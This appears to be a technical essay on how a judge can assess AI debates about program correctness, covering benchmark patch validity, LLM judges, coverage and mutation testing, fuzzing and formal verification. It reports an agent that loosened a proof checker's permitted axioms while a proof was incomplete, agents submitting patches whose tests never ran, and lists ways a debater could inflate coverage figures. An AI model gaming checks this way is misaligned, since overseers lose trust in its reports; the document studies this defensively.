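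Wang and colleagues then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developer's. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches, but a patch can behave differently from the developer's without being wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be incorrect and four to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the problem report didn't specify what the program should do in the disputed case. From this they estimate that 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

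One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that rejected points with imaginary coordinates. Under one setting, it also rejected ordinary points. The agent turned the check off under that setting, which fixed the reported bug but also made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

Even with an error rate of 11%, the suites are quite useful, since someone who accepted every plausible patch would have been right in most cases. But the rate depends partly on the agents. With the same tests, an agent that wrote more wrong patches would also get more of them through. The true rate is probably higher than 11%, because the figure includes only wrong patches that the researchers could expose and agree on.

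### Judges who see the patch but not the missing case

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied models doing the judge's job without a debate. They collected 411 traces, or records of an agent's steps, patch and closing summary, from agents built on GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The official tests determined which patches counted as correct. Smaller or older models, which the paper calls reviewers, then had to accept or reject each patch or say that they were uncertain.

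The main set held 154 traces from GPT-5.4, of which 101 were defective. In 76 of those the agent had left something out. An omission is hard to see in a patch, which shows only what changed. In one example the task was to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain database query. The agent added this guard:

```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
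    raise ValueError(...)
```

The guard looks right, but in Python the integer 1 equals True, so the guard finds 1 among the permitted values and lets it through. The agent had written a test that tries the value 1 and expects an error, which would have exposed the bug. When the agent tried to run it, the test program found no tests, and the agent submitted its patch anyway. A judge who saw a sensible guard with a matching test could not have known that the test had never run.

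The smallest judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reviewed nine patches with omissions from the set that the researchers used to design the study. Given only the task and the patch, it accepted all nine. GPT-4.1 did little better, with a detection rate of 27%. None of the six judges did best when it read the agent's entire record. Another set contained 137 submissions with no code changes, and Llama accepted 64 of them.

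Guo and colleagues also gave judges organised but unchecked notes listing the requirements, the changed code and possible gaps. The notes made judges more likely to reject both correct and defective patches. With them, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches and 86% of the correct ones on the design set. Precise and true information worked much better. In 15 artificial cases, each made by deleting one branch from a working patch, telling Llama exactly what was missing raised its detection rate from 7% to 100%. An attacker in a debate could supply such information if it found the omission.

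For comparison, the researchers gave the judges the official test results. The table covers 122 traces that the researchers had not used to design the study.

| Judge | Detection rate, unchecked notes | False alarm rate, unchecked notes | Detection rate, official results | False alarm rate, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
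| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because these judges saw the results of the same official tests that defined which patches were correct. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit. Even with those results, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model often labeled the official tests as failed and quoted as evidence a line showing that they had passed. When a test result settles the question, a few lines of ordinary code should apply it instead of a model.

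### Failing and passing tests that a model wrote

Outside a benchmark there are no official tests to consult. Guo and colleagues therefore built a procedure that makes its own evidence and stops as soon as one step gives a verdict:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If an automatic check of the code finds an error that the patch caused, reject.
3. Have a model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) write a test from the task and the patch. Keep the test only if the unpatched program fails it because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched program, accept if it passes and reject if it fails.
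4. If there is still no verdict, ask Llama for five votes, with the option of abstaining.

After the design was frozen, it was run once on 121 traces from GPT-5.4; a 122nd was lost to a storage problem. The procedure decided 89% of the cases and got a third of those decisions wrong. Its detection rate was 76% and its false alarm rate was 66%. Since 89 of the 121 patches were defective, rejecting every patch would have been wrong in only 26% of cases. The published rates imply that the procedure accepted 19 patches, of which four were correct. On 59 traces from Gemini, 26% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 25% for rejecting every patch.

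The last step received 85 of the 121 patches and caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. Guo and colleagues describe the procedure as a stress test and don't recommend relying on it.

The generated tests seem to show Dijkstra's asymmetry. Rejecting a patch that failed its test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support rejecting a patch, whereas one pass can't establish that a patch is correct.

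However, much of the contrast comes from the sample. Since 74% of the patches were defective, a coin toss would have been correct in about 74% of its rejections and 26% of its acceptances, and the tests did barely better.

The paper doesn't give the counts behind the two percentages, but they can be worked out from its other figures. The first three steps settled 36 cases, 14 or 15 of which were empty patches, and made two false rejections. With at most two errors, 82% must be 9 of 11. Subtracting those 11 cases and the empty patches from the 36 leaves at most 11 for the passing tests, so 30% must be 3 of 10.

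| Generated test | Defective patches | Correct patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Passes | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Of these 21 patches, 16 (76%) were defective. Nine of the 16 defective patches and 2 of the 5 correct ones failed the tests. A failure therefore raised the probability of a defect from 76% to 82%, and a pass lowered it to 70%. If those failure rates held in a sample with equal numbers of defective and correct patches, a rejection and an acceptance would each be right about 58% of the time, rather than 82% and 30%. With only 21 cases, the true rates could be quite different.

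Dijkstra's claim concerns tests with a correct oracle, so none of this contradicts it. A model can write a test that is too strict or too lenient. For one Django task, the generated test checked for behaviour that the task didn't require, and the developer's patch failed it. For another, the test checked only part of the required behaviour and passed a patch that the official tests rejected. Guo and colleagues had also worried that a model that could see the patch would write a test to suit it. They found no sign of this on the design set, and tests did worse when the model couldn't see the patch.

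In a debate, the defender can challenge a failing test that requires more than the program is supposed to do. Even if no challenge to a passing test succeeds, the judge learns only that the program works on one input.

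## What do coverage figures add?

A defender whose tests all pass may add that the tests cover 100% of the code, meaning that every part of it ran at least once. A tool measures coverage automatically, and the figure depends on what the tool counts as a part.

### Three ways of counting

Statement coverage counts the executable statements that ran. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, counts the outcomes of decisions. An "if" has two outcomes, so full branch coverage needs tests that exercise both.

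One decision can combine several conditions. Suppose an alarm must sound if a door or a window is open. One test with only the door open and another with both closed produce both outcomes, which gives full branch coverage. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to check the window. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the alarm, that means a third test with only the window open.

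As Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (MC/DC), a decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, the minimum for MC/DC is generally 37 tests, while testing every combination takes almost 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that the tutorial explains, required MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

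The inputs −5 and 7 give the absolute-value function full coverage by all three measures. The input −5 makes the condition true and runs the first return statement, and 7 makes it false and runs the second. There is only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more. Both outputs are correct, so the tests miss the bug. The inputs −2,147,483,648 and 7 also give full coverage, but the first exposes the bug. Coverage can't distinguish the two suites because it measures only which code ran, not which values the tests tried.

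A coverage figure also doesn't show whether the tests checked the outputs. A test can call the function with −2,147,483,648, discard the result and pass. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) summarises a study by Zhang and Mesbah, which found that the number of checks in Java test suites correlated strongly with the suites' effectiveness.

Finally, coverage cannot count code that the programmer should have written and didn't. If the function had to meet the specification of Java's absExact, it would need a statement that throws an exception for the smallest integer. That statement is missing, so the total doesn't include it and coverage stays at 100%. This is a serious limitation, since most of the defective patches in Guo and colleagues' main set left something out.

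Hayhurst and colleagues warn that tests written from the code can't find requirements that the code doesn't implement. People who write such tests also tend to take the program's actual output as the expected one. Under DO-178B, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure coverage. If the tests never run some of the code, the tests or the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may do something that nobody asked for.

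### A line that ran five million times

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for encoding and decoding video. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, says that automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. It doesn't identify the line or explain where the count comes from. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical account by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), shows how so many runs could miss the flaw.

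An H.264 video frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The slice counter has 32 bits, but each table entry has only 16. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice". If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is also number 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as part of that slice, writes outside its allotted memory and crashes.

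Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so the code can run on them any number of times without failing. Much of FFmpeg's testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program millions of randomly generated files and checks for crashes. This flaw causes a crash, so the oracle was adequate, but the fuzzers lacked a file with enough slices, just as the tests of the absolute-value function lacked one particular integer.

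The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite notices when the code is wrong. It works as follows:

1. Run the suite on the original program. Every test must pass.
2. Make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different comparison or a missing call.
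3. Run the suite on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant.
4. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input. No test can kill them.
5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of mutants that remain. The result is the mutation score.

Here are five mutants of the absolute-value function and what happens to them when the tests are −5 and 7:

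- `x < 0` becomes `x > 0`. The mutant returns −5 for −5, so the suite kills it.
- `return -x` becomes `return x`. The suite kills this one in the same way.
- `return x` becomes `return -x`. The mutant returns −7 for 7, and the suite kills it.
- `x < 0` becomes `x < -1`. This mutant is wrong only for −1, which the suite doesn't try, so it survives.
- `x < 0` becomes `x <= 0`. The only input affected is 0, and −0 is 0, so the mutant is equivalent.

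The suite kills three of the four mutants that count, a score of 75%. The tester can see from the survivor what to add. A test with −1 raises the score to 100%, but the bug is still there.

| Test inputs | Coverage (all three measures) | Mutation score | Finds the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and 7, outputs unchecked | 100% | 0% | No |
| −5 and 7 | 100% | 75% | No |
| −5, −1 and 7 | 100% | 100% | No |
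| −2,147,483,648 and 7 | 100% | None | Yes |

The last suite has no score because mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original program, and this suite's first test fails. The method therefore excludes the test that would settle the debate. A mutation score measures how well a suite detects certain changes to the program, assuming the original program is correct.

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and sorting them by hand is slow. Researchers often assume that any mutant the developers' full suite fails to kill is equivalent, which gives the full suite a perfect score by definition.

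### Does coverage predict fault detection?

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used mutants to test whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They then calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, where 1 means that both measures rank the suites in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

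Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites cover more code and kill more mutants. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find undertested code but is a poor target.

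At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared suites from about 250 Java projects, because developers usually evaluate one suite rather than choose between several. Statement coverage predicted mutant kills well, and adding a measure of size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes objected that size might look irrelevant in such a model only because coverage already contains much of the same information.

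Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on a reanalysis, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that holding suite size fixed is a mistake. Developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, not to reach a set number such as 30, and the suite grows as a result. Coverage and size are also so closely related that fixing one necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other.

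Chen, Gopinath and colleagues instead took 231 real faults in Java programs and built suites by adding a test only if it covered something new. These suites found more faults than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants until every coverable part had run. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice, and choosing further tests to kill mutants found more faults. This seems the better experiment for deciding which test to write next, but it doesn't make a high coverage figure strong evidence that a given program is correct.

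The study most relevant to AI debate is *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), in which 11 models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. Each model saw the buggy version in one run and the repaired version in another. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one.

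When the models saw repaired code, those whose test suites had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. That correlation is based on only 13 data points, some of which come from the same model run with and without extended reasoning. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models saw buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to detection, however the researchers compared the suites.

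In one example, a method for comparing texts wrongly treated "abc" as different from the same three letters stored in another kind of text object. A model wrote a test expecting the two to be equal when it saw the correct code, but unequal when it saw the buggy code. The test written from the buggy code covers the faulty line, checks the output, and passes because of the bug.

In a debate, nobody knows in advance whether the program is correct, so a defender that writes its tests from the program may copy bugs into them. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found coverage uninformative in this situation. The models they studied are now outdated, and newer ones may copy fewer bugs, but a coverage figure still wouldn't show when they had copied one.

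### How well do mutants stand in for real faults?

Most mutants are one-line errors, while real bugs can involve a misunderstood requirement or several files. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared the two using 357 real faults from five Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants were also more likely to detect the real fault. This relationship was stronger than the one between statement coverage and fault detection, and it remained after the researchers controlled for coverage.

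Papadakis and colleagues (2018) studied 231 of these faults and found only a weak relationship among suites of equal size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues attribute much of that result to the statistics. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect one of the faults, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests detects it 91% of the time. When nearly all suites detect the fault, there is little variation to predict, and even a perfect relationship could give a correlation of no more than about 0.56.

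Evidence from industry is also fairly favourable. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and a set of past high-priority faults. They found that mutants were coupled with real faults, meaning that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant on the change that introduced the fault. A developer could have prevented the bug by writing a test to kill that mutant.

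Language models can make mutants that resemble a particular kind of bug. Meta's system, described by Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, starts from a description of an earlier privacy bug. It uses separate prompts to have Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) introduce similar faults into other code, judge whether each mutant is equivalent to the original, and write a test that fails on the mutant and passes on the original.

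From 10,795 classes (units of code), the system produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It judged that 4,660 of them behaved differently from the original code, and it wrote 571 tests that killed mutants the existing tests had missed. Of those 571 tests, 277 did not increase line coverage, so a team that accepted only tests that raise it would have rejected almost half. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% relevant.

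The check for equivalent mutants was right 79% of the time when it called a mutant equivalent, but it found only 47% of the equivalent ones. Many of those it missed differed from the original only in a comment announcing a bug. After ordinary software stripped out added comments and removed identical copies, the two figures rose to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that these higher figures reflect how obvious most of the mutants were.

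Meta's system keeps only tests that pass on the current code. The tests can therefore catch later changes that break the code, but they can't show that it is broken now.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to find

Coverage data can also help estimate how much a fuzzing campaign has left to discover. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who samples animals and wants to know how many species remain unseen. A "species" can be any feature of a run that a tool can record, such as a branch that the input reaches.

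The estimate uses a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. Let n be the number of inputs so far and f₁ the number of species that exactly one input has shown. The probability that the next input shows a new species is then approximately:

U(n) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs, and 20 branches have each run on only one of them. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is then 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. Branches seen only once were nearly missed, so having many of them suggests that others remain unseen. If no input has exposed an error, the first one to do so would also count as a discovery. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimated chance of a discovery, U(n), as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, and shows how to extrapolate to longer campaigns.

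This statistical estimate can be too low. If a fuzzer tries 1,000 random integers on the absolute-value function, each branch will run about 500 times. No branch will have run exactly once, so the estimate is zero, but the true probability is one in 4.3 billion for each input. As with the 3/n bound, a tiny failure rate does not rule out a bug that an attacker can trigger at will.

The method also assumes that the fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The bound covers only errors triggered by inputs that the fuzzer could generate. If a fuzzer never puts 65,536 slices in one frame, its residual risk can approach zero while the FFmpeg flaw remains.

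### Reading a coverage report

A judge can infer more from low coverage than from high coverage. If a suite runs 60% of the statements, its passing tests are no evidence about what the other 40% do. If a passing suite runs every statement, the judge knows only that no statement crashed or failed a check on the values tried. To learn more, the judge has to look at those values, the expected outputs and where those outputs came from.

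A debater who wants a better figure can get one without better tests:

- It can call every function and check nothing, or record whatever the program returns as the expected output.
- It can choose the easiest measure. Written as the single statement `return (x < 0) ? -x : x`, which returns −x for negative x and x otherwise, the absolute-value function reaches 100% statement coverage with the input 7 alone. Its branch coverage is 50%.
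- It can shrink the total. If the tests run 90 of 100 statements and the other ten handle errors, deleting the error handling raises coverage to 100% and makes the program worse.

Mutation scores also depend on what the total includes. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one score is 26% if mutants in code that no test ran count as survivors and 41% if they are excluded. Both conventions are in use, so a score means little unless the debater says which one applies.

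The report may also describe something other than the program under debate, such as an older version or a few selected files. *Silent Success* (2026) documents nine cases in which people used a check to support a stronger claim than it justified. In seven, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake.

The judge should therefore run the coverage tool itself, on the exact program in dispute and with every file included. It can also plant a few faults that the defender hasn't seen and check whether any tests fail because of them. An attacker can use the same coverage report to look for a counterexample, starting with the statements that never ran and then trying those that ran only on ordinary values.

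## When can a proof show that there is no bug?

A test suite checks only the inputs that somebody tried, however much of the code it covers. A formal proof can cover every input, and a judge can check it mechanically. But while every bug has a counterexample, some correct programs have no proof, and for others the only known proof is enormous.

### No procedure works for every program

Suppose a computer can apply the specification and every run has a time limit. An attacker can then try all allowed inputs in order of length and will eventually find a bug if the program has one. If the program has no bug and there are infinitely many allowed inputs, the search never ends, and the judge can't tell from its progress that it will find nothing.

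No procedure can close this gap for every program. For any program Q, we can write a program R that takes a number n, runs Q for n steps, and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The specification of R requires it to return 0 for every n, so R has a bug if and only if Q ever stops.

If a procedure could confirm the absence of bugs whenever there are none, then running it on R would confirm that Q never stops, if that is true. If Q does stop, running Q reveals it. Together, the two methods would decide for any program whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

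People can and often do prove that particular programs are correct. But for any fixed set of proof rules the judge accepts, some correct program can't be proved correct, unless the rules also allow proofs of false statements. Otherwise, searching through all possible proofs would confirm every correct program and no incorrect ones, which no procedure can do.

### Short certificates and long ones

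If inputs are at most n bits long, a certificate of absence always exists, because the defender can in principle try every input and list the results. But that list covers about 2ⁿ runs, which is far too long for most values of n. It therefore matters whether a short certificate exists, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A counterexample is a single input, so it is short, and the judge can check it quickly if the program is reasonably fast. The question "Does this program fail on some n-bit input?" is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Is this program right on every n-bit input?" is in coNP, the class in which every "no" has such a certificate, but the defender needs one for "yes".

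Nobody knows whether every correct program of this kind has a short certificate. Deciding whether such a program can fail is among the hardest problems in NP, so all the correct ones have short certificates only if NP and coNP are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Krajicek (2026), in *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators*, shows that they differ if a hypothesis about a search problem on proofs and a further assumption both hold, but both remain open. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that P differs from NP, which is another open problem.

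This applies to certificates that the judge reads from start to finish. A judge who can question the prover may need to read much less. Many individual programs also have short proofs, including the repaired absolute-value function.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how large the difference can be. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be red. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that such a colouring exists for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825.

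A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that no colouring works for the first 7,825 means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ candidates. Heule and colleagues did this with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores.

The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, which was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct it. Reconstructing it takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking it takes another 16,000.

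In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can have neither colour. This reason is easy to state, but it is hard to prove that every valid colouring gives those four numbers this pattern. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a proof exists that a person could read.

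### A proof that fails at one number

To prove something about the absolute-value function, the defender first needs a formal specification. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. As *AxDafny* (2026) explains, its `requires` clauses state assumptions about the input and its `ensures` clauses state guarantees about the output. In that style, the specification from the debate is:

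```
requires  -2147483648 <= x <= 2147483647
ensures   result >= 0
ensures   result == x or result == -x
```

In the specification, −x is the ordinary mathematical negative, which can be as large as necessary. The code uses the machine's negation, which has to fit into 32 bits. A verifier combines the code and the specification into statements called verification conditions. If they are all true, the program meets its specification on every allowed input. This function has one for each branch:

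- If x ≥ 0, then x is at least 0 and equals x or −x.
- If x < 0, then the machine's negation of x is at least 0 and equals x or −x.

The condition for x ≥ 0 is obviously true. For x < 0, the proof needs the machine's negation of x to equal −x, which holds as long as −x is at most 2,147,483,647. But the `requires` clause allows −x to be as large as 2,147,483,648. The proof attempt therefore fails, but only because of the input −2,147,483,648. The defender's informal argument in the debate went wrong at the same point.

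One change to the precondition repairs the proof:

```
requires  -2147483648 < x <= 2147483647
```

With the smallest integer excluded, −x always fits, and the proof covers the remaining 4,294,967,295 inputs without running the function on any of them. Callers are now responsible for avoiding the excluded input, and if a caller is itself a verified program, its proof must show that it never passes that input. The other repair, returning a 64-bit result, doesn't change the original precondition.

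A failed proof does not show that there is a bug. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Wayne fixed a real out-of-range error that Dafny had found in a function that returns the element before x. Dafny then reported another out-of-range error, this time in the specification, for an empty list. The list could not be empty, because the function had just found x in it, but Dafny couldn't prove this without a hint. The attacker can use an unfinished proof to decide where to look, but still needs a counterexample.

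### What the checker verifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks the proofs. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, use it to verify programs written in the language Rust:

1. Software translates the program and its specification into Lean. Together they form a theorem, which says that the program returns a result satisfying the specification for every allowed input.
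2. A model writes a proof of the theorem.
3. The kernel checks that the proof follows Lean's fixed rules and establishes exactly this theorem.
4. A comparison with the original file confirms that the model added only a proof and did not change the theorem.
5. Lean lists the axioms that the proof relies on. If there are any besides the three standard ones, the system rejects the proof. This also catches `sorry`, the word that stands for a missing part of a Lean proof.

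The judge needs neither to understand the proof nor to trust its author, but has to rely on several other things:

- The specification must express what people want. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel certifies only the formal statement.
- The translation must have the same meaning as the program. Serbanuta and colleagues ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the Rust code. This part of the argument therefore rests on testing.
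- The kernel must not accept invalid proofs.
- The compiler, the other supporting software and the hardware must work. Amazon, for example, uses verified Lean code in a data-sharing service to add random noise that protects privacy. Slides from Lean (2026) note that a custom tool extracts the code from Lean, so users have to trust that tool. Brucker, in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, recommends tests to check whether the real system meets such assumptions.

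In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula proposed a similar arrangement for running code from strangers. The computer that will run the code publishes a safety policy, and the code's producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out the verification condition for itself and checks the proof against it. If the proof passes, the computer can run the program any number of times without further checks. If somebody has tampered with the code or the proof, the check usually fails. If it succeeds, the program still obeys the policy.

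In a debate, a defender could act as the producer and the judge as the receiver. But safety in this sense is much weaker than correctness. Necula's main example is a hand-written routine that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the routine reads only permitted memory and returns an integer, so a routine that always returned 0 would satisfy the same safety policy.

### Certificates for smaller claims

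For a function with a single 32-bit input, the defender can test every input and let the judge repeat the run. Brucker notes that such a complete test would justify as much confidence as a formal proof. It also has the advantage of testing the compiler and the processor along with the code. But the result might not hold for a different compiler, and it depends on the test oracle.

A short proof can replace many tests. Wayne suggests dividing the inputs into classes, proving that if the program is right for one member of a class it is right for all of them, and then testing one member of each class. For the absolute-value function, testing 7, −5 and the smallest integer would be enough. A defender who forgets that the smallest integer is special would put it in the same class as −5, and the proof for that class would fail.

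Bounded model checking covers all inputs up to a chosen size. The tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its contents. It then gives a SAT solver a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input within the bound makes the program fail. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the program has no bug within the bound. The absolute-value function has no loops, so the result would cover all its inputs. For FFmpeg, checking every frame with up to 1,000 slices would have missed the flaw that needs 65,536 slices.

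A certifying algorithm supplies evidence with each answer. Suppose a program outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 120 and 84. It can add the numbers −2 and 3 as a witness, because −2 × 120 + 3 × 84 = 12. The judge checks this sum and checks that 12 divides both 120 and 84. Any common divisor of 120 and 84 must also divide the sum, so it can't be greater than 12.

The judge now knows the answer is right without having seen the program. The program may get the next answer wrong, but then it can't supply a valid witness. Modern SAT solvers, for example, return a solution if there is one and can write out a proof if there isn't. If the judge only needs to rely on particular outputs, checking a witness for each may be enough, without proving anything about the program.

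### Bugs in verified software

CompCert is a C compiler whose optimisation stages are proved to preserve the meaning of the program. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers on random programs generated by their tool Csmith. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages, as Kiran Gopinathan recalls in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

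Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in 2017 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The proofs relied on false assumptions about the surrounding software, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code.

Gopinathan's own test, in April 2026, had a similar outcome. It targeted lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Gopinathan removed the proofs and documentation so that they wouldn't discourage the attacker, a Claude agent. In more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

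One bug was in the part that reads archive headers, which nobody had written proofs for. If the header of a 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs depend. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. As with the absolute-value function, the result may not fit. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for 64 bits and wraps around to 23, so the program can write far beyond the space it has reserved.

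According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the company submitted four sets of changes over two days in February 2026 to fix vulnerabilities and other problems in libcrux, a cryptographic library whose makers advertised it as formally verified. In March it added a fifth finding, a flaw in decryption code that allows denial-of-service attacks. A judge who hears that software is "verified" should therefore ask which parts the proofs cover and what they establish about those parts.

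### False proofs that passed

A bug in the proof checker may be worse, because it could let someone prove anything. In versions of Lean before 4.20, the `apply?` command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say this happened in at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025.

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. The release notes from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one using GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramana Kumar found the other and published an AI-assisted "disproof" that used it against the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as expecting more of this because AIs "are really good at exploiting soundness bugs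 in the kernels".

Kumar's false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. According to the developers, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda had a different bug, and the proof exploited both. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week, and a fix was available. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part. Knight and Leveson's students made overlapping mistakes even without copying. Independent checkers are still worth using, since a false proof has to pass all of them, and Lean's developers recommend keeping both the kernel and nanoda up to date.

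In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. The company had found a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of a text.

Most of these exploits took deliberate effort, but a defender rewarded for winning in training may make that effort. It might also tamper with the checks around the kernel. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an agent that loosened the list of permitted axioms while part of a proof was still missing. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later. The judge should therefore control the checker and its settings, just as it should run the attacker's tests itself.

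### What models can prove, and at what cost

Wayne considered testing more useful than proof in most cases, partly because a proof takes orders of magnitude more work than a few tests. Because of models, that objection largely no longer applies to short programs with a given specification.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, assembled about a thousand competitive-programming problems, each with a specification, a correct Rust program and a proof. They gave ten models one attempt at each task. The best of them, GPT-5.5, had these success rates:

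| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

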